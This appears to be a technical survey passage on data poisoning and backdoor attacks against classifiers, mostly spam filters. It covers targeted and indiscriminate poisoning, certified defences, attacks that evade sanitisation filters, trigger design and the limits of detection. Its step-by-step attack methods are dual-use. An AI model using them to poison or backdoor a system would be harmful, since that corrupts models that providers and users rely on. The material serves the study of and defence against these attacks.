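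Such small probabilities are common when failure means a high overall error. For the filter with 20 words and 3.5 billion possible rules, the PAC formula for clean data shows that a learner that fits a million messages has an error above 1% with probability at most 3.5 billion times e^(−10,000). The theorem therefore guarantees this failure only to an attacker who can replace about 7% of the data. An attacker with 3,035 correctly labelled replacements can't cause it, because the learned rule still fits at least 99.7% of the original messages and its error on fresh mail stays at about 0.3% or less. The attacker can only influence which messages fall within that 0.3%. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) explains in the same way why such attacks don't contradict defences that limit a classifier's overall error.

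Well-separated data can also make δ₀ tiny for a single target. In the earlier example of two equally common clusters, where every rule gives a whole cluster the same label, the learner can misclassify a message only if the training set contains nothing from that message's cluster, which has probability 2⁻ᵐ. An attacker limited to correct labels has to remove the whole cluster, about half the data, and the bound is 59%. If the target's cluster is only 1% of the mail, the attacker has to remove just that 1%, while the bound is about 7%. Separation protects messages in large clusters much better than those in small ones.

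A provider can also lower δ₀ through its choice of learner. Suppose the learner takes a vote among 10,000 rules, each learned from its own 100 of a million messages. If each rule has a 90% chance of classifying the target correctly, the probability that at least half are wrong is only about e^(−5,100), and the bound rises to about 52,000 replacements. On a typical training set, 9,000 rules are correct, and the attacker has to change the answers of 4,000 of them. Each replacement affects only one rule, so the attacker needs at least about 4,000 replacements.

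The theorem is about making possible errors more likely, and a filter's overall error rate doesn't show which messages it could misclassify. Suppose two filters each misclassify about 1% of mail. The first misclassifies the same newsletters whatever sample it learns from, and almost never makes any other mistake. The second has a 1% chance of misclassifying any given message, depending on the sample. With 3,035 replacements, an attacker can make the second filter misclassify almost any message chosen in advance. The theorem doesn't guarantee that so few replacements would work on the messages that the first filter gets right.

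To tell the two apart, the provider could retrain its filter on fresh samples and see whether the mistakes change. But if the filter makes no mistake on some message in 100 retrainings, the provider can conclude only, with 95% confidence, that δ₀ is below about 3%. It can't tell whether δ₀ is one in a billion, which barely slows the attacker, or e^(−10,000).

If δ₀ is exactly zero because no correctly labelled training set leads to the failure, an attacker limited to correct labels can't cause it. The cautious learner of Blum and colleagues, for example, never flags a legitimate message when its training data is correctly labelled. It flags a message only if every rule that fits the data flags it, and the true rule always fits correctly labelled data. False labels would remove this protection.

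### Finding the replacements

The concentration argument proves that a failing training set is nearby, but it doesn't show how to find it. In the word-count example, swapping 3,035 random messages for fresh ones typically changes the count by about 39, far short of the 1,163 the attacker needs. Etesami and colleagues prove that some simple search methods need exponentially many trials, including any that fixes all its trial training sets in advance and any that tries only training sets within the permitted distance of the original.

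Mahloujifar and Mahmoody had already found an attack that runs in polynomial time if δ₀ is a constant, such as one in 1,000. The attacker goes through the training messages in order and, at each one, estimates the probability of failure given the messages so far, by repeatedly filling the rest of the training set with fresh samples from D and running the learner. The attacker inserts the most damaging replacement if it would raise this probability by at least a threshold λ, or if keeping the message would lower it by at least λ. Otherwise, the attacker keeps the message. The replacements raise the probability of failure, while the messages that are kept move it up and down by small amounts that mostly cancel. Since the attacker doesn't need to know later messages, the attack can run while the provider is still collecting data.

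The threshold λ is about 1/√m, or 0.1 percentage points for a million messages. This causes a problem when δ₀ is smaller than λ. If the probability of failure is one in 10,000, a single message can reduce it to zero, and the attacker would let that message through because the drop is below the threshold.

Etesami and colleagues solve the problem by measuring relative changes in the probability of failure. A drop to zero is then always large enough to trigger a replacement, so with exact probabilities the attack would always cause the failure. For a million messages and δ₀ = 1%, their analysis uses a threshold of about 0.3%, such as a change from 1% to 1.003%. With exact probabilities, the attack makes at most 3,035 replacements on average, twice the 1,517 that suffice with unlimited computing power. The version with estimated probabilities stops if the probability of failure becomes too small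 to estimate, but this rarely happens. Its budget matches the concentration bound up to a constant factor, and its running time is polynomial in m, 1/δ₀ and 1/δ₁.

Polynomial time can still be far too long in practice. With plain simulation, estimating a 1% probability to within a relative error of 0.3% takes about ten million training runs, and the attacker needs such estimates for many messages in turn. If δ₀ is e^(−10,000), no simulation will ever produce a failure. This should not reassure a provider much, since the method is so slow only because it has to work for every learner. An attacker who knows that the filter relies on a supplier's past invoices can find and remove those invoices without any simulation.

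### Randomised learners

The theorem on concentration assumes a deterministic learner. Suppose instead that a filter tosses a biased coin and misclassifies the target with a probability of 1%, whatever its training data. Its average probability of failure is 1%, as before, but no training set is worse than any other, so replacing examples can't make failure more likely. In the analysis by Mahloujifar and colleagues, the gain from p-tampering is proportional to the variance of the failure probability across training sets. For a randomised learner, this variance can be negligible even if the average failure probability is not.

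Randomness in the learner doesn't prevent the attack if the failure probability differs enough between training sets. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that their argument still applies when the training set alone determines whether the bad event occurs. For example, the attacker could aim for training sets on which the learner misclassifies the target more than half the time. If 1% of clean training sets have this property, replacing 3,035 of a million examples is enough to reach one 99% of the time. The learner may still classify the target correctly in almost half of its runs on such a set, so the attacker's success is less certain than against a deterministic learner.

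The simplest defence against a vanishing share of poison is to train on a small random subset, which limits the damage further. If an attacker replaces 3,035 of a million messages, a random subset of 100 contains no poison 74% of the time, so the attacker can raise the probability of failure by at most 26 percentage points. However, the filter is less accurate because it learns from only 100 messages. Neural network training is usually randomised too, since it starts from random weights. If the attacker can't predict the weights, the poisoned training set has to cause the failure for most of them.

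### The objection that only artificial data are at risk

These attacks are a partial answer to the objection that poisoning theory concerns only artificial data. To dismiss them, an email provider would have to show that the failure in question is practically impossible on clean data, which is much harder than showing that its mail looks nothing like the distributions in impossibility proofs.

The training messages also need not be independent. Real mail arrives in campaigns and conversations, so one message often makes another more likely. Etesami and colleagues extend their attack to sequences in which each item may depend on all earlier ones. The attacker replaces items as the data arrive, and each replacement influences what comes next. The attacker's budget remains of the same order.

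The access an attacker would need is a stronger reason for doubt. Replacing 3,035 chosen messages means removing honest ones, which requires access to the provider's stored data or control over what reaches it. A spammer with new accounts can only add messages. This is enough against some filters, such as the one that counts a word, because the spammer can add correctly labelled messages containing that word. It doesn't work against the filter that needs only one of a supplier's invoices in its training data.

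## Linear models on real datasets: why some are easy to poison

*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measures how much an attacker who can only add training examples can raise the overall error of a linear classifier on seven datasets. The same share of poison raised the error by about 2 percentage points on one dataset and by more than 30 on another. Nobody designed these datasets to make learning fail, so ordinary datasets must differ in some property that strongly affects how easy they are to poison.

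### Error increases at 3% poison

In these experiments η is 3% of the clean data, or 2.9% of the total. The attacker knows the clean training set, the test set and the learning algorithm, and can give the added examples any label. No filter is used to remove them. The learner is either a support vector machine, which uses the hinge loss, or logistic regression, which uses a smoother loss of similar shape.

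Suya and colleagues ran four attacks and reported the most damaging result. The influence attack shifts the poisoned examples step by step in whichever direction raises the test loss of the retrained classifier. The min-max attack repeatedly adds the permitted example that the current classifier gets most wrong. In the KKT and model-targeted attacks, the attacker first trains a bad classifier on flipped labels, then searches for poisoned examples that make the learner end up with that classifier.

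Three of the datasets are pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, where the task is to tell, say, a 6 from a 9. Dogfish contains photographs of dogs and fish, each described by 2,048 numbers that a neural network computed from the image. Adult contains census records, and the classifier predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Enron is a spam dataset of about 4,100 training emails, described by how often each of about 5,100 words occurs. Filtered Enron leaves out the 3% of emails closest to the boundary of the clean classifier. The results for the support vector machine were as follows:

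| Dataset | Error without poison | Increase in percentage points | Separability ÷ spread | Separability ÷ constraint size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

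Logistic regression gave similar results, with increases in error between 1.8 and 33.1 points. The four attacks mostly did about equally well on any one dataset, which suggests that the differences between datasets come from the data. The error without poison predicts these differences poorly. Filtered Enron is almost perfectly separable and lost the most accuracy, while Adult lost little, even though the clean classifier is wrong on a fifth of its records.

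Suya and colleagues count an attack as effective if it raises the error by more than the share of training data that is poisoned. By that standard, the attacks failed on MNIST 6–9, although the error rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3.0%. They note that in security applications, the ratio of the error after poisoning to the error before may matter more than the difference.

The figure for Dogfish is less certain than the others. With only 1,800 training images and 2,048 features, the attack overfitted to the test images the attacker could see. At 3% poison, the classifier was wrong on 31.8% of the test images but only 6.5% of the clean training images, so Suya and colleagues took both into account.

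### Separability, spread and constraint size

The last two columns of the table are based on the score, w·x, that the clean classifier gives each example. The separability is the distance between the average scores of the two classes, and the spread is the standard deviation of the scores within a class. The constraint size is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores among permitted examples. Multiplying all the weights by ten multiplies these three quantities by ten but changes no prediction, so dividing the separability by the spread and by the constraint size makes datasets comparable.

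The examples an attacker may use depend on the application. A pixel must have a value between 0 and 1, so even the strangest image can't have a very extreme score. For Enron, Suya and colleagues let each word count take any value between the lowest and the highest in the real emails. A poisoned email may therefore contain every word that suggests spam, each at its highest count in any real email, and still carry the label "legitimate", which gives it a score far more extreme than any real email's. The average scores of spam and legitimate mail differ by only 1% of the range of scores open to the attacker, compared with 24% for MNIST 6–9.

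### The best attack on two Gaussians

To find out what an optimal attacker could achieve, Suya and colleagues solved a case with one feature and unlimited data. Half of the messages are legitimate and half are spam, and the feature is Gaussian in each class, with the same spread but different means. The classifier flags either everything above a threshold or everything below it. The feature of a poisoned message may take any value between −u and u. An optimal attacker needs at most two kinds of poison: messages at u labeled "legitimate" and messages at −u labeled "spam".

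Suppose legitimate mail has mean −3 and spam has mean 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The clean classifier puts its threshold at 0 and has an error of 0.14%. An attacker with η = 3% tries to move the threshold. Every message with a nonzero hinge loss contributes a gradient of the same size to the threshold, however far away the message lies. The threshold therefore moves only until the gradients from honest messages balance those from the poisoned ones, which happens after half a standard deviation. The error rises to 0.32%.

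The attacker can also try to reverse the direction. With the correct direction, honest messages have an average hinge loss of 0.008, and a poisoned message at distance u has a loss of 1 + u. With the reversed direction, the honest messages have an average loss of 4.00, but the poison fits perfectly and has none. The learner chooses whichever total is smaller, so it reverses once

0.03 · (1 + u) ≥ 4.00 − 0.008,

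or when u is at least about 132. The classifier is then wrong on 99.9% of mail. If the class means are only ±0.5, the classes overlap heavily and the reversal takes far less extreme poison:

| Class means | Error without poison | Error with poison within ±5 | Distance needed for reversal | Error after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±3 | 0.14% | 0.32% | 132 | 99.9% |
| ±0.5 | 30.85% | 30.92% | 27 | 69.1% |

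The jump is abrupt because the theorem fixes the size of the weight, so the learner can choose only its sign. In practice the learner can also shrink the weight, which reduces the loss from distant poison. This also brings the scores of honest messages closer together, so a small shift in the threshold misclassifies more of them. When Suya and colleagues simulated this case, the error rose gradually as they allowed the poison to lie further out.

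A free weight also makes the reversal easier. Let the class means be −m and m, and let the attacker divide the poison equally between the two ends of the allowed interval, −u and u. At a weight of zero, the clean messages pull the weight in the correct direction with an average strength of m, and the poison pulls it the other way with a strength of ηu. The classifier therefore reverses when u exceeds m/η. With η = 0.03, this threshold is 100 for means of ±3 and about 17 for means of ±0.5. Since the separability is 2m and the constraint size is 2u, the classifier reverses exactly when η exceeds the ratio of separability to constraint size. In the table of datasets, only the two versions of Enron have a ratio below 0.03. The result also fits Talwar's guarantee for the hinge loss, in which the tolerated poisoning rate is on the order of the margin.

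With thousands of features, a learner has many alternatives to completely reversing the clean classifier. On Enron the error reached 34.8%, far below the 97% that a complete reversal would give.

### How much of the damage is due to the learner

On Enron, the error rose by more than ten times the share of poison. If some rule in the class is always right, empirical risk minimisation has a worst-case error limit of η/(1 − η), where η is the poisoned share of the total data. That limit is exactly 3% here, and a randomised learner can halve it. The error of a standard learner on ordinary email thus rose far more than the best learner's would even on the two-point distribution of Kearns and Li.

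The difference comes largely from the loss function. Empirical risk minimisation counts mistakes, so a false message has the same influence however extreme it is. The hinge loss of a misclassified message grows with its distance from the boundary. For example, an attacker might add 30 poisoned messages at a distance of 133 to 1,000 honest messages from the Gaussians with means ±3. The correct direction then makes about 31 mistakes and the reversed one about 999, so a learner that counts mistakes still chooses the correct direction. But the total hinge loss is about 4,030 for the correct direction and 4,000 for the reversed one, so a support vector machine chooses the reversed direction. Practical software uses the hinge loss or a similar loss because finding the linear rule with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard.

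In the Gaussian example the data are unlimited, so the loss function alone accounts for the gap between an error of about 3% at most and one of 99.9%. The comparison is harder to interpret for Enron, because the 3% limit assumes a sample large enough to represent D, and Enron has more words than training emails. A learner that minimized only the number of training mistakes could fit almost any labels on so few emails, and might do badly on new mail even without an attacker.

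The measured increase was close to 3 points on two of the digit pairs and on Adult. The attacker has no extreme examples to use against the support vector machine on these data, although the model is in principle no better protected.

### Evidence for the two ratios

Suya and colleagues stress that their table shows only a correlation. Its seven rows are also not all independent, since three come from MNIST and two from Enron. A further experiment on MNIST 1–7 gives better evidence that the constraint size matters. They left the clean images unchanged but let poisoned images have pixel values up to c, although real images cannot exceed 1. The error increase grew from 2.4 points at c = 1 to 4.9 at c = 3 and 15.6 at c = 10.

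Spread seems to have its own effect. In another experiment, replacing the 30% of digits farthest from the boundary with ten copies of the 3% nearest to it hardly changed the clean error, but poison then raised the error by 8.1 points instead of 2.4. The replacement lowered both ratios, with separability divided by constraint size falling to 0.12. Doubling the permitted pixel values had also lowered that ratio to 0.12, but poison then raised the error by only 3.6 points. Most of the additional damage therefore probably came from the crowding of digits near the boundary.

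Adult fits the explanation only because Suya and colleagues calculated its ratios on just the test examples that the clean classifier gets right. On all test examples, Adult's separability divided by spread drops from 9.65 to 1.45, close to the value for Enron, while the other datasets change much less. They argue that examples which are wrong from the start can't add to the increase in error, which is reasonable. But leaving them out also makes any dataset look better separated, and Adult is the only dataset where this changes whether the first ratio fits. Adult's second ratio is 0.18 on all test examples, which is still clearly different from Enron's.

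A provider can change these ratios by changing how it represents its data. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, using features from neural networks of varying quality. Better networks produced features with higher ratios, and 3% poison then did less harm. The correlation between each ratio and the error increase was −0.98. When the networks had not been trained on trucks or ships, the correlations were weaker, at −0.66 for spread and −0.90 for constraint size. In both experiments the attacker had no influence on the networks, which a provider can't assume if it downloads a network from a stranger.

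All of these measurements could understate the danger because they come from known attacks. On Enron, several attacks did less damage when they had more poison to use. Suya and colleagues prove that under mild conditions an attacker can use up any extra budget without weakening the attack, so these attacks are suboptimal even on the dataset where known attacks do the most harm. The ratios also describe only the overall error. For a single target, Suya and colleagues expect its position relative to the boundary to matter too, and *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) studies that problem.

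### Certificates for a given dataset

An upper bound that holds for every attack would settle whether a dataset is robust. Suya and colleagues prove one for linear classifiers from a short chain of inequalities. The error of the poisoned classifier is at most its average hinge loss on the clean data. Adding its loss on the poison can only make this larger. Since training minimises the total, the total is no larger than it would be for the clean classifier. Therefore

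error after poisoning ≤ clean loss + η · (loss at the largest permitted outlier).

High separability and low spread keep the clean loss small, and a small constraint size limits the outlier's distance. But the bound is very loose. In the example with means ±3 and poison within ±5, the theorem uses the whole width of 10 as the outlier's distance and gives a bound of 0.008 + 0.03 × 11, or about 34%, while the true figure is 0.32%.

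Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, had already used the same inequality in a sharper way. It holds for any classifier on the right-hand side, so they search for the one that makes the bound smallest. Their algorithm repeatedly finds the permitted example with the highest loss under the current classifier and then adjusts the classifier towards fitting it. The best bound found along the way is the certificate, and the examples together form an attack. On large datasets the training loss that this attack causes nearly equals the certified value, so the certificate can't be much too high as a statement about the loss. It has this form:

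*For this dataset, this filter and this learner, no attacker who adds a share η of examples can raise the training loss above the certified value.*

The analysis still assumes the worst possible attacker, but it uses real data. The result doesn't extend to other datasets, and it applies to error on fresh data only if the training loss is close to the test loss and the filter removes no important clean examples. The calculation also needs the clean data, which a provider under attack doesn't have, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend the method for comparing defences during development.

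For an undefended support vector machine and 3% poison, Suya and colleagues computed approximate upper bounds on error of 20.1% on MNIST 1–7 and 34.9% on Dogfish. The best attacks raised error to only 3.6% and 8.7%. The true worst case for MNIST 1–7 may lie between 3.6% and about 20%, so its robustness at this level remains unproven.

A filter can narrow this range considerably. Steinhardt and colleagues assumed a filter that knows the true average of each class and removes examples too far from it. With 30% poison, they certified an error of at most 7% on MNIST 1–7 and 10% on Dogfish, and no attack they tried produced an error above 4%. These bounds are lower than those for 3% poison without a filter, because the filter so tightly limits where the attacker can place poisoned examples. The same kind of filter failed on IMDB, a set of film reviews described by almost 90,000 words, where an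 attack with 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant words, which give the attacker more ways to alter examples without moving the classes further apart.

No provider knows the true class averages, and if it estimates them from the training data, the attacker can influence the filter. With up to 5% poison, this made little difference on the two image datasets. With 30%, Steinhardt and colleagues raised the error to 40% on MNIST 1–7 and 22% on Dogfish by placing almost all the poison at one point. This moved the average of the poison's class so far that the filter measured distances along a different line, on which the poison looked normal.

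### Attacks that pass the filters

Removing suspicious examples before training is called data sanitisation. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five filters that each discard the most unusual 5% of each class. Two measure an example's distance from its class average, one in all directions and the other only along the line between the two class averages. The others discard examples that a first classifier fits badly, examples that lie outside the main directions of the data, or examples far from their five nearest neighbours. None of the earlier attacks they tried got past these filters. Their new attacks did, and with 3% poison raised the error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB.

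Filters that look for isolated examples are easy to fool, because an attacker can place poisoned examples close together. If the attacker adds six copies of the same strange email, each copy has five very close neighbours. Koh and colleagues prove that bunching the poison doesn't weaken an attack on a support vector machine when the permitted examples of each class form a convex set. Any model the attacker can produce with some number of poisoned examples, they can also produce by placing the same number at just two points, one in each class. A provider could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can get around this by adding a little random noise to each copy.

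Filters based on class averages are harder to manipulate with 3% poison, so the attacker looks for the most damaging examples that still pass the filter. How much damage these can do depends on the data. When Suya and colleagues applied two such filters to MNIST 1–7 with 10% poison, the error increase fell from 7.7 points to 1.0. On Enron with 3% poison, it fell only from 31.9 points to 25.6. The filters had raised Enron's separability relative to constraint size from 0.01 to 0.11, well above η, but the other ratio stayed at 1.18, so limiting outliers is apparently not enough when the classes lie so close together.

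A provider might also try stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights to reduce the influence of any one example. Koh and colleagues found that this can make poisoning more damaging. A heavily regularised classifier is less able to fit a small group of poisoned examples, and under the hinge loss, examples it hasn't fitted continue to influence its weights.

These filters all work automatically. A poisoned email that passes them is a list of word counts, which might not correspond to any grammatical sentence. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a human expert could still notice it, but they were considering systems with too much data for anyone to read.

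### Neural networks

The certificates require a convex loss, so they don't carry over to neural networks. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that without convexity, an attacker could steer training into a bad local minimum. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) works out how the weights of a linear regression align with a signal that the poisoned examples share. Its experiments on deep networks succeeded, but its theory doesn't extend to them either. Most of what is known about the overall error of poisoned networks therefore comes from attacks.

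For some years those attacks were weak. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) describes the existing ones as relatively ineffective against modern architectures. It studies attackers who want training to end at particular bad parameters, and finds that some parameters cannot be reached until the share of poison exceeds an easily computed threshold. Much as in a support vector machine, training can stop at the chosen parameters only if the poison cancels the pull of the clean data there, and a few poisoned examples may not pull hard enough.

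Their improved attack, Gradient Canceling, shows that the failure of an earlier attack is weak evidence that a model is hard to poison. Suya and colleagues quote results for a small network on all ten MNIST digits with 3% poison. The attack from *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022), by the same three researchers, raised the error by 1.1 percentage points, while Gradient Canceling raised it by 9.6. On CIFAR-10 photographs, Gradient Canceling reduced a larger network's accuracy from about 95% to 81%.

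The two ratios only partly explain these results. Suya and colleagues applied them to the features in a network's last layer. When the networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 had similar designs, CIFAR-10 had lower ratios and lost more accuracy. With the larger network, CIFAR-10 still lost more accuracy than MNIST, even though its ratios were higher.

Existing guarantees also don't limit how much worse an attack could get. A defence that trains 500 networks on separate parts of CIFAR-10 and takes a vote, as in the theory of targeted poisoning, certifies none of its predictions once the attacker controls 0.5% of the data. The best attack that Suya and colleagues cite used six times as much poison against a single network, which still classified four out of five images correctly. They think an unknown attack is unlikely to be able to reduce accuracy to zero with 0.5% poison, but no theorem rules it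 out.

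## Backdoors and inputs that clean data do not cover

If an attack raises a filter's overall error by 30 percentage points, the provider will notice as soon as it tests the filter on trusted mail. The same test shows almost nothing about a backdoor, because the filter misbehaves only on messages that contain the trigger, and none of the trusted messages do.

Suppose a spammer puts the string "zq7" in the footer of 500 advertisements and gets them into a training set of ten million messages, labelled as legitimate mail. The filter learns to pass any message containing that string. The corruption rate η is 0.005%, so empirical risk minimisation guarantees an error of at most about 0.01% on clean mail. This guarantee holds even though the spammer can now deliver almost any advertisement, because error is measured under the clean distribution D, where messages containing "zq7" have probability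 zero.

Bounds on the targeted error also average over targets drawn from D, so they don't cover the attack either. But the certificate from the vote used against targeted poisoning holds for any single input, including one with a trigger. If the messages are split into 100,000 groups of 100, the 500 false messages can affect at most 0.5% of the groups.

### Memorization capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, ask which learning problems allow such an attack. Their attacker picks a trigger that leaves the true label of every clean message unchanged, since an advertisement with an odd string is still an advertisement. The attacker then adds the trigger to random spam messages and puts them in the training set labeled as legitimate. For the attack to succeed, some rule in the class must fit both the clean and the poisoned data perfectly, and a learner that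 fits its training data must classify nearly all spam with the trigger as legitimate, however many clean examples it has.

Whether this is possible depends on the memorization capacity, which Manoj and Blum define for a class, a distribution D and a true rule:

*The memorization capacity is the largest number of disjoint sets of inputs to which the class can assign labels in every combination, one label per set, while still agreeing with the true rule with probability 1 under D.*

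Memorization capacity is never larger than the VC dimension, because it counts only the freedom that remains once the rule is right on clean data. Manoj and Blum prove that a successful backdoor exists exactly when this capacity, counted only over sets of triggered spam that the attacker can produce, is at least 1. With a capacity of k, the attacker can plant k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger.

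Their main example is a linear classifier with d features on data that occupy only s dimensions. For instance, a mail filter might have weights for 5,100 words, of which clean mail uses 5,000. The attacker picks one of the 100 unused words as a trigger. Its weight has no effect on clean scores because the word never appears in clean mail. If no clean message scores above 10, a weight of −11 makes the filter pass every message in which the word occurs once. Each of the other unused words can have its own weight, so the capacity is at least d − s, or 100.

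The number of poisoned messages needed does not depend on the amount of clean data. Take the earlier class of rules that require, forbid or ignore each of 20 words, and suppose clean mail never contains the twentieth. Adding "the twentieth word must be absent" to the true rule changes nothing on clean mail. The new rule lets through every poisoned message, and these messages are a random sample of triggered spam, so the PAC formula applies to them as it does to clean data. With 532 poisoned messages, a learner that fits all its training data will let through at least 95% of triggered spam, with 99% confidence. Those messages make up about 0.5% of a training set of 100,000 and 0.005% of a training set of ten million.

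*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that one poisoned message can be enough to plant a backdoor in these models. In a linear spam filter, if the clean data already fix the weights of all the other words, only the trigger's weight can change to fit the false label. The attacker can therefore add the trigger to an advertisement with an extremely high spam score and label it as legitimate, which forces the trigger's weight far below zero.

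The attacker doesn't need to know which dimensions are free. In 10,000 dimensions, a random direction has only about 10% of its length inside any given 100-dimensional subspace, so it is nearly orthogonal to clean data that lies in that subspace. Manoj and Blum show that a random trigger works when d is at least of order s · log(s)/γ², where γ is the margin.

Some problems have no capacity and therefore no backdoor. Suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed over a ball, and the class contains all linear rules whose boundary passes through the centre. Any boundary other than the true one mislabels a wedge of the ball, and some of the clean data lie in that wedge. The true rule is therefore the only one in the class that is correct with probability 1, and a trigger that keeps the input inside the ball can't change its label.

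For other classes, the capacity can be above zero even when the clean data cover every input. Suppose messages have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true rule switches from legitimate to spam once, but the learner's rules may switch up to nine times. The eight spare switches allow four exceptions, each for a single exact score such as 0.731. A single score has probability zero, so these exceptions add no error on clean data, and the capacity is at least 4.

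A provider can reduce the capacity by restricting the class. If it knows that clean data have a margin γ, it can accept only rules that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side, with a weight vector no longer than 1/γ. To fit a spam message and its triggered copy, such a rule must let the trigger lower the score by at least 2, which requires a trigger at least 2γ long. With shorter triggers and enough poison, no acceptable rule fits the training set, so the provider can tell that something is wrong. As with the guarantees for linear classifiers, this is useful only if the margin is wide.

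### How rare the trigger must be

Memorization capacity requires agreement with probability exactly 1. A wedge with probability 10⁻²⁰ therefore counts as covered, although no real training set would contain an example from it. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2024) replaces this yes-or-no condition with a measure of how much triggered and clean inputs overlap.

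In their model, the attacker shifts a randomly selected share η of the training examples by the same trigger vector and gives them the target label. The attack succeeds if the poisoned model's error, on both clean and triggered inputs, is of the same order as that of a model trained on clean data. They bound these errors by the sum of two terms. The first is the learner's ordinary statistical error, which shrinks with more data. The second depends on the probability that a clean input lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average, measured in the trigger's direction. More data do not reduce this second term. Where clean and triggered inputs overlap, the model has to make the same prediction for both.

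For a trigger of a given length, the best direction is therefore the one in which clean data vary least. If the data are Gaussian and vary in every direction, the trigger's length must grow like √(ln n), where n is the number of training examples, because the clean model's error keeps falling and the overlap has to fall with it. Going from 10,000 to 100 million examples doubles ln n, so the trigger has to be only about 1.4 times as long. If the clean data don't vary at all in some direction, as with an unused word, a trigger of any length in that direction succeeds.

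Wang, Xian and colleagues tested the effect of size on a neural network by placing a small square in the lower-right corner of 5% of the images and varying its brightness:

| Brightness of the square (0 to 255) | MNIST, clean accuracy | MNIST, backdoor success | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 72% | 82% | 51% |
| 3 | 89% | 91% | 81% | 62% |
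| 10 | 98% | 97% | 87% | 80% |
| 30 | 99% | 99% | 93% | 99% |

Faint squares worked badly and also reduced accuracy on clean images, as the overlap argument predicts. The MNIST result fits the theorem less well. The corner of an MNIST image is almost always black, so a square of brightness 1 should have been enough. The theorem assumes that the learner does about as well on the poisoned distribution as on the clean one, but a network trained on a limited sample may not learn to detect such a small difference.

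Strengthening the trigger in the training data can make a backdoor attack less successful. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) kept the test-time trigger fixed and varied only the strength of the training trigger. For regularised linear models whose number of features is within a constant factor of the number of examples, the attack's success peaks and then declines as the training trigger gets stronger. A likely reason is that the model can fit the false labels with only a small weight on a strong trigger, and this weight has little effect when the test-time trigger is weaker. They also prove that, for the squared loss, the most damaging trigger direction is the one in which the data vary least.

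### Edge-case backdoors

An attacker can also use rare inputs unmodified, without an artificial trigger. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan et al., 2020) calls a set of examples *p*-edge-case if every input in it has probability at most *p* under D, for some small *p*. The definition excludes inputs with probability zero because these are easier to detect. The attacker can choose any labels for the examples.

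The experiments in "Attack of the Tails" simulate federated learning, in which many users train a shared model on their own data and a server averages the results. In one experiment, the attackers labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. The model was trained on CIFAR-10, an image dataset that has many planes but none of Southwest's. In another, they labelled handwritten sevens from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records as ones. The simplest version of the attack changes only the attacker's data, while some others also manipulate the model that the attacker sends back. The attack worked best when the attacker's data mixed rare and ordinary images.

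Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues isolated the effect of the distribution by giving honest users some of the rare images with correct labels. In all five tasks, the attack weakened as honest users' share of these images grew, though it was still fairly strong when they held half. In the two-rule argument for malicious noise, the attacker has to match the number of honest examples in the disputed region, which is zero if no honest user has a photograph of a Southwest plane.

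Defences that discard unusual data can prevent a model from learning to handle it. One such defence, Krum, uses only the user's update that is closest to the others. In one test, ten honest users had correctly labelled Southwest planes, and Krum never accepted an update from any of them or from the attacker. In another, one honest user had 588 correctly labelled photographs of planes from a different airline, WOW. Krum stopped the backdoor but also excluded this user, and the model then did badly on WOW planes.

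### What detection has to assume

A provider might instead look for the poisoned examples and delete them. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that this task is not even well defined without assumptions about the data. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained model towards answering "cat". The same training set could have come from people who like to photograph cats in hats. The argument has this form:

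*For every detector that sees only the training set, there is a training set that could have arisen either honestly or through an attack.*

Khaddaj and colleagues support this with examples rather than a formal proof, but the argument has the same logic as Kearns and Li's, in which two explanations fit the same data. Some triggers work even though no attacker planted them. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball", and antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10 models. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of injected backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data.

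Every defence therefore relies on some assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues describe how the usual ones fail. Many defences rely on poisoned examples forming a separate group in the network's internal representation, but an attacker who knows this can prevent it. Others are designed to find small triggers, but a trigger can be as large as a hat. A third group relies on poisoned examples reducing accuracy on clean ones, which may not happen when the poison is correctly labelled. The voting defences work only if features that occur in many examples are enough for good accuracy, which Khaddaj and colleagues consider unrealistic because many useful features occur in only a few.

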